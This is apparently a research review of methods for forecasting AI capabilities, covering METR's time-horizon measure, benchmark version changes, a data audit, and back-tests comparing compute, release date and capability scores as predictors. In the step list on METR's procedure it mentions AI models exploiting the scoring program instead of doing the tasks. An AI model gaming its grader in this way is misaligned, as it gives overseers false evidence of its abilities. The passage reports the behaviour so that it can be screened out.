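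### Forecasts that need only an order

Many practical questions do not require a scale with equal intervals. Whether Google's next model will beat today's best depends only on which is better. How far one developer trails another in time also depends only on the models' order and dates. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026. The first model with a higher score was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind the record. Stretching the scale would change the scores but not this gap, although the margins of error would still affect which model counts as the first to do better.

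To forecast when AI will reach a level that no model has reached yet, a forecaster also needs a scale on which past progress was regular and a reason to expect it to stay regular. On Epoch AI's trend, for example, the best model should score 50% in September 2027 on a benchmark with a difficulty of 180 points. A forecaster who uses K instead gets the same date by assuming that K grows exponentially, but gets June 2028 by drawing a straight line through the trend's values of K for October 2025 and October 2026. The choice of unit is harmless by itself, but expecting progress to follow a straight line in that unit is a substantial assumption, which later results can test.

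A scale needs true intervals to support claims about amounts of progress, such as that AI now improves twice as fast as in 2023, that the next three years will bring as much progress as the last three, or that extra compute brings diminishing returns. A forecaster can replace such a claim with one about something people can count, such as the odds of success on a fixed set of tasks or the compute needed to match a particular older model. The answer may then depend on the quantity chosen. For example, a forecast about software engineering may show an acceleration that a forecast about unfamiliar problems does not.

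## Task length as a measure: METR's time horizon and an audit of the data

Most people understand an hour of work better than ten points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, therefore measures capability in hours. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long those tasks take people.

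### From timed people to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. The estimate takes four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the time the task took during quality checks.
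2. The AI model attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work.
3. METR fits an S-curve to the results, where t is the human time for a task:

   P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

4. The fitted value of h is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives exactly 50% when t equals h. The other fitted number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

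Success usually falls gradually as tasks get longer, so the horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale of task length, so it implies 20% success on tasks of about 52 hours.

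The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for how long a model can run unattended. A model usually finishes a task faster than a person would. The horizon also describes a set of tasks as a whole rather than each task in it. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

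A task's length is the time it would take a newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. An employee who knows the code would often need less time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace two hours of that employee's work. Each task also has to be a coherent whole. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks rather than as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

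Time horizons use a familiar unit, but equal steps on the scale may still not be equally hard, a problem that the capabilities index also has. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for AI barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so part of the fast growth in the following two years came from crossing that range. The leading models of 2026 have horizons well above it.

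### Two versions and several doubling times

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. In its original analysis of March 2025, METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) replaced the original task set, now called version 1.0. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

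| Models included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the first row is of little use to a forecaster because METR did not re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and used their old estimates in both columns. Where METR had new measurements, growth was faster on the new tasks. Growth was also faster in later periods on both versions, so a forecaster has to choose a starting year as well as a task set.

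### Models that outran the task set

The new version could reliably measure frontier models for only a few months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. (Ajeya Cotra, who built the Biological Anchors model, now works at METR.) Locating the 50% point requires tasks both shorter and longer than it, and the set had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

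METR responded with a set of much longer tasks, which it used for an update in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming more difficult to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Timing people on week-long tasks is slow and expensive, and a reliable average would require many attempts.

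ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis treating the human times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

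An error that multiplies every human time by the same amount does not change the doubling time, so the trend in time horizons is more reliable than their absolute values. But if METR happened to use more skilled people on harder tasks, the error would grow with task length and distort the trend too. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

A larger uncertainty concerns work that no program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update included some tasks of this kind. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal notes, however, that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier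 had been clearly below it. These tasks are too few to fit a trend.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use of AI. At 80% success, the horizon on real work was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam derived those estimates from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The gap is still far larger than the factor of 2.3 from errors in human timing, and Naam finds it has been growing. The most likely explanation is that real work is messier than METR's tasks, as METR says.

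### The case for an S-curve

All of these doubling times assume exponential growth. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They used the version 1.0 horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

They first fitted a single S-curve to the horizons, measured in minutes. It was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. Their second model splits progress into two parts:

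h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here d is the release date, b is an S-curve for the base model and r is an S-curve for reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. The parts multiply because reasoning training needs a good base model. According to the fit, base models improved fastest around 21 November 2024 and reasoning would improve fastest around 6 June 2026, after which the horizon would level off.

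Ge and colleagues justify this model by proving that a product of several S-curves, each starting later than the last, keeps growing roughly exponentially until the final one matures. Steady growth in the past could therefore have come from one lasting process or from a series of short-lived ones. In the second case, the steady growth ends when no new technique arrives in time.

Ge and colleagues' evidence that S-curves fit better is weak. They report a mean squared error of 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted the single S-curve to minimise this error, whereas METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the longest horizons. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 20% adds about 1,200 to the sum of squares, while predicting eight minutes for a four-minute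 horizon adds only 16. The S-curves also have more adjustable parameters, and all the errors are measured on the AI models used for fitting. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and present the plateau as a plausible alternative, without claiming to have refuted METR.

### Both curves against later models

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point. The record horizon was 94 minutes in April 2025 and 109 minutes in July, so the single S-curve implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours. METR had already published a horizon above that ceiling on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared. It estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though the interval started below two hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 removed most of the doubt that the ceiling had been passed, because even the low end of its interval was 5.3 hours.

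The two-part model has to be tested after about 3 July 2026, because its projection stays close to METR's until then. METR's seven-month trend, extended from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gives a time horizon of about six hours on that date. After that, the reasoning part can at most double. The base part can also at most double, but will probably grow much less because its steepest point is long past. The plateau must therefore be below 24 hours and is more likely near 12.

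For METR's trends, the table starts from Claude Opus 4.5 and counts 320 days, to early October 2026:

| Basis of the projection | Horizon in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | at most about 3.5 hours |
| Base and reasoning S-curves | under 24 hours, probably near 12 |
| Doubling every 196 days (since 2019) | 15 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days (version 1.1, since 2023) | 29 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days (version 1.1, since 2024) | 65 hours |
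| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours |

Progress on tasks of this kind did not plateau, and it was much faster than METR's original seven-month trend. The result lies between the two faster trends and implies a doubling time of about 110 days, which matches the 3.6 months reported in November. Even Cotra's January forecast, which allowed for some acceleration, had a median of 24 hours for the end of the year.

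The 40-hour figure comes from a new task set whose human times are mostly estimated. If those estimates were too high by a factor of 2.3, the true figure would be 17 hours, just under the highest ceiling the two-part model allows. But a plateau should also have lengthened the doubling time, which instead became shorter.

Ge and colleagues could answer that developers found another technique, which would add a third S-curve. Their argument was always conditional on breakthroughs stopping, which protects the general idea from refutation. But that condition also means a forecaster can't date a plateau from the curve without knowing when the last breakthrough will be.

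### An audit of 62 systems

Forecasters might hope to settle such disputes by relating horizons to their causes, especially training compute. Costa (2026) set out to build such a forecast but found that the public data could not support it, so *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* audits the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems and 12 benchmarks, counting each revision of a benchmark separately, with evidence up to 12 August 2026.

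| | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Both compute and time horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Time horizon only | 19 | 0 |
| Compute only | 1 | 35 |
| Total | 27 | 35 |

The data include compute estimates for 43 systems and horizons for 26, but only seven systems have both. A forecaster needs both values for the same system to relate compute to horizon. The missing compute values are not a random sample, because developers of closed models increasingly keep their compute secret. Estimates are missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all of the audit's closed systems from 2026. A line fitted to the seven systems with both values would rest on older models and be least informative about the frontier.

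Costa selected the 62 systems and warns that they are not a census. The zero for open-weight systems also depends on the audit's use of version 1.1. METR's update log lists 2025 measurements of DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, all made before that version. A forecaster could add such models but would have to combine horizons from two task sets.

The audit also found that one organisation supplies most of the measurements. Of 71 quantitative results in the record, 52 (73%) come from METR's version 1.1. Costa summarises the concentration with a Herfindahl index, which economists use for market shares:

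H = Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the share of results from source i. H is 0.542 and 1/H is 1.85, so the record is slightly less varied than if two sources had contributed equally.

The count of 52 equals two horizons, at 50% and 80% success, for each of 26 systems. METR reads both from the same curve, so counting each system once would be fairer and would lower METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%. Under either count, most of the measurements come from METR. If its tasks favour some kind of skill, all of those measurements share the bias, and adding more models from the same programme won't reveal it.

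### What a change of version does to a growth rate

Seven systems had horizons on both version 1.0 and version 1.1, which allowed Costa to estimate how one scale converts to the other:

log₂(new horizon) = α + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon)

With a slope of exactly 1, the new tasks would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave growth rates unchanged. A slope above 1 stretches the scale, so that short horizons get shorter relative to long ones. METR's own table of shared models confirms the direction:

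| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The older models' measured horizons fell and the newer models' rose, although none of the models had changed. With the estimated slope of 1.206, tenfold growth on the old version becomes about sixteenfold growth on the new one (10^1.206), and a doubling time of seven months becomes about 5.8 months (7 / 1.206). Going from a five-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes about five doublings. That is 35 months at the first rate and 29 at the second, so swapping some of the tasks brings the forecast forward by half a year.

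The correction is uncertain. The 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so tenfold growth could become anything from 10.5-fold to 25-fold. Fitting the same equation to the table above gives a slope of 1.26 instead of 1.206, probably because METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements in March 2026. The slope is above 1 mostly because of the two versions of GPT-4. Among the other five models it is about 1.03, although they are too few and too close together to rule out 1.2. It would be risky to apply the correction to horizons of days or weeks, or to the years before 2023, for which METR re-ran no models.

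Costa calculates that a reliable test for a 10% stretch would need about 31 shared models with a similar spread. With the seven available, a test could reliably detect only a stretch of about 25% or more. METR could help by choosing shared models in advance that span the whole range of horizons, including the oldest models that still run. This gets harder every year because companies withdraw old models.

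The same problem affects ordinary scores, and the result also depends on the scale used. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.976 on the logit scale, close to the slope of 1 that a simple shift would give. It was 1.312 on raw percentages and 1.984 on the logarithm of the score. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and more answer choices, so even a slope near 1 on the logit scale doesn't prove that both tests measure the same ability.

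### What a dated forecast has to specify

Costa concludes that dated forecasts are still worth making, provided that they state the measurements behind the date. A defensible one must specify at least:

1. the target, defined so that people can check it, and the kinds of task or system it covers
2. the benchmark and its version, any changes to its tasks, and the method for linking versions
3. the exact model, its software and tools, the way its answers are graded, and how much computing it may use per task
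4. the systems for which both the predictor and the outcome are known, and how the forecaster handles missing values
5. where the measurements come from, how far the sources depend on one another, and whether anyone has replicated them
6. a back-test with rules fixed in advance, which checks the forecast against later results even after the benchmark changes

Take the claim that AI will soon be able to do a month of human work. Suppose the horizon was 40 hours in October 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months. The date still depends on details that such claims often leave out:

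| Specification | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | May 2027 |
| The same, if the 40 hours are 2.3 times too high | October 2027 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success, with the same gap between the two rates as for Claude Opus 4.5 | June 2028 |
| OpenAI's internal work, 80% success, starting from Naam's 16 minutes | July 2029 |

All four rows use the same growth rate, so someone who expects a month-long horizon in 2027 may agree about the pace of progress with someone who expects it in 2029. The date in the last row is probably too early, because Naam found slower growth on internal work.

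## Compute, release date and capability scores tested as predictors

A forecaster can predict next year's benchmark scores from training compute, release date or models' results on other tests. These predictors can be compared by back-testing, which means predicting later results using only earlier ones and measuring the errors. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) back-tested all three on one set of models, using methods that build on two studies from 2024.

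### From compute to capability scores

David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) starts from compute. It relates a score to the logarithm of training compute, C, with the usual S-curve:

score = σ(α + β log C)

According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen could predict average performance across many tasks this way, but not performance on single tasks. Kearns fitted similar curves to 4,395 models, using the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) in place of compute. Model size explained 52% of the variation in scores on one task, about funny misspellings of names, but only 12% on another, a puzzle about who is telling the truth.

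Model families also differ in how much performance they get from the same compute, so a single curve for all of them will be wrong for most. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto addressed this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* by putting a capability score, S, between compute and the result. With a single capability, their model is

logit(score) = α + βS

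S = θ log C + ν

The values of α and β are the same for all models, while θ and ν differ between families. Suppose two families each gain one unit of S for every tenfold increase in compute, but one starts half a unit ahead. That family needs about a third as much compute as the other to reach any given score. A forecaster who knows S doesn't need to know which family a model belongs to.

To estimate S, the researchers applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. This method finds the weighted averages of the scores that best summarise how the models differ. The first average, called the first principal component, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

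For the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and predicted the results of 30 larger ones. They used tasks on which performance had seemed to stay near chance and then jump. Capability scores predicted the larger models' results much better than compute did. The formulas the researchers published in May 2024 also made good predictions for models released later, such as Llama 3.1 405B.

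The method even worked for GPT-4 on two tests of AI agents, although OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's training compute. That evidence is weaker because it covers only three held-out results. More importantly for forecasters, a model has no capability score until someone tests it, so the method can predict how GPT-4 will do on a new task but not how good the best model of 2028 will be.

### Six ways to forecast a score

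Pimpale and colleagues added the missing step from a date or a compute budget to a capability score. They tested two inputs, release date and the logarithm of training compute, and three routes from each input to a benchmark score:

- The direct route fits one S-curve from the input to the score.
- The second route fits a straight line from the input to the first principal component, and then an S-curve from the component to the score.
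- The third does the same with a model's Chatbot Arena rating, known as its Elo rating.

Developers often train small models on far more text than would be efficient, to make them cheap to run. The researchers therefore replaced each model's compute figure with the smallest amount of compute that should give the same error in predicting text.

The back-test used 38 models with downloadable weights, dated from March 2023 to September 2024, and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of such models' results. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth. This procedure, called an expanding window, keeps later results out of the fit.

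They began with a simpler question: how well does each quantity predict a score if its value for the new model is already known?

| Known quantity | Typical error |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.068 |
| Elo rating | 0.080 |
| Logarithm of compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

The errors are root mean squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.068 is about 7 percentage points. The researchers left each benchmark out of the principal component used to predict it.

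Release date was the worst predictor because developers release weak and strong models at the same time. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-72B both came out in September 2024, but the first scored 17% on MMLU-Pro and the second scored 56%. Qwen2.5-72B had about 140 times as much training compute before the adjustment.

Some of the error probably comes from the benchmark scores rather than the predictors. Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the 38 models on MMLU-Pro, scores 1% on the leaderboard's hard mathematics problems, while its predecessor scores 38%. The scoring program most likely failed to recognise Qwen2.5-72B's answers.

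The second comparison is closer to real forecasting. The capability score of a future model is unknown, so the method has to predict it from compute or date. The researchers also measured errors only on frontier models, those at the upper edge of the data:

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the first principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |
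| Through the Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |

### Why date overtakes compute

Release date was the worst predictor in the first test, but the two best forecasts in the second test start from it. The main reason is that the second test leaves out the many small models that made date a poor predictor. A forecaster who only wants to predict the leading model can ignore a 1-billion-parameter model released in the same month.

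Release date also reflects improvements in training methods, which a curve fitted to older models' compute does not. If developers learn to get the same performance from a third of the compute, newer models will score above that curve. The trend in scores by release date already includes such improvements, as long as they continue at the usual rate.

Even so, compute predicted slightly better than date on the direct route, so date's advantage depends on the intermediate score. Going through that score lets the forecaster estimate each benchmark's S-curve from all the models and use the frontier models only for the straight line. The direct route has only a few frontier models for estimating each curve.

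Predicting through an intermediate capability score doesn't always help, as the error of 0.197 for compute through Elo shows. A close fit to past data didn't guarantee a good forecast, since every straight line in the study, including the one from compute to Elo, explained more than 91% of the variation in the frontier data.

The difference between 0.082 and 0.105 is also quite uncertain because few models were available for testing. When the frontier is defined by release date, only nine of the 38 models were on it for MMLU-Pro, and only four of these came from the periods used for testing. If each of the six benchmarks supplied four independent errors, chance would make a figure like 0.105 uncertain by about 0.015. The true uncertainty is larger because the same few models recur on several benchmarks.

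The two columns also don't cover exactly the same models, because the paper defines the frontier differently for each. A model is on the date frontier if no earlier model beats it, and on the compute frontier if no model with less compute beats it. On MMLU-Pro, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini is on the compute frontier but was far behind the best models at its release. Some of the test periods lasted only about two months, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead. They support using date together with a capability score for near-term forecasts, but don't establish that date is generally a better predictor than compute.

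### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast results on three benchmarks for AI agents by predicting Elo ratings from release dates and benchmark results from Elo ratings. The principal component had done slightly better in the back-test, but Elo ratings, unlike compute figures, were available for almost all leading models.

The researchers made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test. The "low-elicitation" forecast assumed a simple harness with a few basic tools, and they ran 17 models with this harness. The "high-elicitation" forecast also used the best published results, which often came from a harness built for the benchmark. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks with the simple harness and 62% with the best public one.

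| Forecast for SWE-bench Verified | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Simple harness, January 2026 | 54% | about 77% |
| Best result, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| Best result reaches 90% | March 2026 | 93.9% by April 2026 |
| Simple harness reaches 90% | January 2028 | 97% by September 2026 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* dates this score to 24 November 2025 and lists nothing higher before April 2026, and Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* traces it to Anthropic's own announcement. The same model scored 76.8% with a simple harness that gave it only a command line, ranking first in results published by the programmer Simon Willison. Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which was not yet generally available. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% with the minimal harness Mini-SWE-agent in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*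 (2026).

The forecast of the best result for January 2026 was 6 points too high, but the predicted date for reaching 90% was nearly right. The forecast for a simple harness was 23 points too low, and its predicted date for 90% will be more than a year too late. Pimpale and colleagues expected a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate harnesses, but the actual gap was about 4. The most plausible reason is that developers had trained models to plan, use tools and check their own work, which elaborate harnesses had previously helped them do.

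The comparison isn't perfectly like for like. Willison's figure is for a high reasoning setting, and the low-elicitation forecast assumed no extra computing per answer. The highest scores may also be partly due to the memorised solutions that OpenAI found.

Elo was a questionable intermediate score for programming. GPT-4o mini, rated 1274, solved 8% of the tasks with the simple harness, while the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated 1268, solved 27%. Chatbot Arena's users mostly judge conversation, and a model can do well at that without being able to repair software.

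For Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, the paper predicted January 2026 scores of 55% with a simple harness and 66% with the best one. These forecasts are hard to check precisely because Cybench has only 40 tasks. The two forecasts differ by four or five tasks, and a score of 60% has a standard error of nearly 8 points. The forecasts also required a long extrapolation, because the best model in the researchers' own runs had solved only 20% of the tasks.

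The forecast for RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts at machine-learning research, was even less precise. Its central estimate was that agents would match the experts in December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Whether a capability score is just model size

If capability scores predict better than compute, they might contain information that compute does not, or they might mostly be a cleaner measurement of compute. Kearns examined this using the 4,395 models mentioned above and their results on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection.

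Kearns started with factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but allows each task's score to include its own error. One dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. Parameter count explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor. He concludes that the factor is largely a proxy for model size, and that researchers who call it "general ability" are mistaking a design choice for a capability.

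His alternative, the structured capabilities model, treats size as a cause of several abilities, each of which then affects the scores:

size → abilities → scores

It also applies a logit transformation to the scores. This model has three substantial factors rather than one dominant one, and they account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. They seem to correspond to simple counting and parsing, to reasoning and common sense, and to keeping track of many steps.

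Transforming the scores seems to be the main reason the dominant factor disappeared. In Kearns's own analysis, a version with the transformed scores and no information about size produced almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns instead credits the explicit treatment of size.

To compare predictions, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He fitted the link to the missing task on the lowest 80% of its scores and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared errors, on the transformed scale, were:

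| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 |

Parameter count was the worst of the three predictors on all 19 tasks. The evidence that the structured model predicts better than the principal components is much weaker. The structured model did better on 12 tasks, but the average difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task about sequences of events. This test doesn't show that separating size from ability improves predictions, though it may be the better idea in theory.

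Size is less useful for leading models because developers rarely publish it. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, therefore used release date in a similar analysis of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. Date alone explained about half of the variation in the dominant factor. Newer models really are better, so that half is not simply an artefact.

Zhu also used 96 model configurations with complete results to predict scores on four tests meant to represent professional work or tool use. Release timing and scale explained 46% of the variation in scores among models left out of the fit. A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77%, and a combination of three factors explained 81%. Capability scores predicted best, as they had in the first comparison by Pimpale and colleagues. In both cases, though, the models' results on the other tests were already available,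 and the models Zhu left out weren't necessarily newer than the rest.

Both studies therefore support using a capability score to summarize an existing model, but forecasters can't use either study to predict how fast scores will rise.

### What training compute leaves out

Training compute used to mean the compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a lot of compute for post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or reason, and for inference, when the finished model produces an answer. Both can raise scores without more pre-training compute.

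Zhang and colleagues found that post-training matters much more for some tasks than for others. Using data from 2022 to 2026, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models of a given size should exceed at the start and end of that period. For models with 13 billion parameters, this score rose from 3% to 94% on hard competition mathematics, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. They don't attribute the whole rise to post-training, because some of the newer models may have had more training data. But a forecast based on size would have missed nearly all of the progress in mathematics.

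Base models, which have had no post-training, showed the same contrast. They scored close to the best for their compute on knowledge tests, but well below it on mathematics and following instructions. Some larger base models scored below smaller ones, while the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. Compute thus seems to predict the best performance a model can reach after post-training better than it predicts the base model's performance.

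The effect of inference compute is easiest to see when the model stays the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly in February 2026, when Epoch changed its harness and raised the limits on how much text models could use. The models were not retrained, but because both changes were made together, it is unclear how much the extra text contributed. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares the coding and science scores of 34 leading models and reports that inference compute alone can move a model 7.8 points away from the usual relation between the two.

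Ho and colleagues note that every model that raised their estimated frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, a type that typically uses more inference compute. A forecast fitted to pre-training compute before then had no variable for the shift to reasoning models. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast also lacked one, and they warned that it might therefore be too cautious.

A forecaster could in principle use separate figures for pre-training compute, post-training compute and compute per answer, but even the first is often unknown, as Costa's audit showed. Release dates are public, and a trend over time reflects all three without anyone having to measure them.

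### The case for compute

Release date is a convenient predictor, but developers improve AI models by using more chips and data, running more experiments and finding better methods. A capability trend based on release dates works only while these keep growing together as they did before. Someone who extends such a trend to 2030 is also forecasting that compute will keep growing, usually without saying so.

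A back-test can't reveal this weakness if compute grew steadily throughout the period it covers. The 38 models in the main back-test span only 18 months of rapid growth, when compute at the frontier rose in step with release date. Release date may have been the best predictor in that test and still predict badly if a shortage of chips, money or electricity slows the growth of compute.

Forecasters can also use compute to estimate how a policy would affect AI progress. For a government considering limits on chip exports, they can estimate what would happen if compute grew half as fast, whereas a line through past release dates gives the same forecast with or without the limits. Forecasters may also be able to spot a coming slowdown in budgets and construction plans years before it appears in any benchmark.

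Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. They start with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A measures how efficiently current methods use that compute. E is the compute developers spend on experiments to find better methods. A positive β means that improvements get harder to find as methods get better.

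Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This ratio settles at a constant value only when A grows λ/β times as fast as E. Experimental compute therefore determines how fast methods improve in the long run. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the result is

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. The researchers estimate it at about 0.45, so doubling training compute alone would lengthen the horizon by about 37%. If γ and λ/β stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

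This makes compute more important than it seems in calculations that hold the improvement of methods fixed. In the earlier example with the Epoch Capabilities Index, slower compute growth reduced only one of two sources of progress. In this model it reduces both, because better methods come from experiments, which need chips.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the result to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. A one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it would arrive seven years later than on the simple trend. Longer horizons and higher success rates are delayed more, because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown.

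Suppose, using more recent figures, that horizons double every 3.6 months while compute grows fivefold a year. If compute growth then dropped to 2.5-fold a year, the same proportionality would lengthen the doubling time to 6.3 months. From a horizon of 40 hours in October 2026, reaching a working month (167 hours) would take 13 months instead of 7, and reaching a working year (2,000 hours) would take 36 months instead of 20.

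### How far the proportionality holds

Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, but that alone is weak evidence that growth in one caused growth in the other, because any two quantities that grow at steady rates have a fixed ratio between those rates, even if the quantities are unrelated. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for evidence within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in compute but use nearly the same methods.

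The horizon rose roughly in a straight line with compute on logarithmic scales, with a similar slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, or 95% after an adjustment for inefficient training. But the researchers inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. If the flattening is real, a slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

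The assumption that only experimental compute improves methods is more doubtful, since researchers' work presumably matters too. When Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small, but this estimate assumes that the researchers are human and that their number keeps growing at its past rate.

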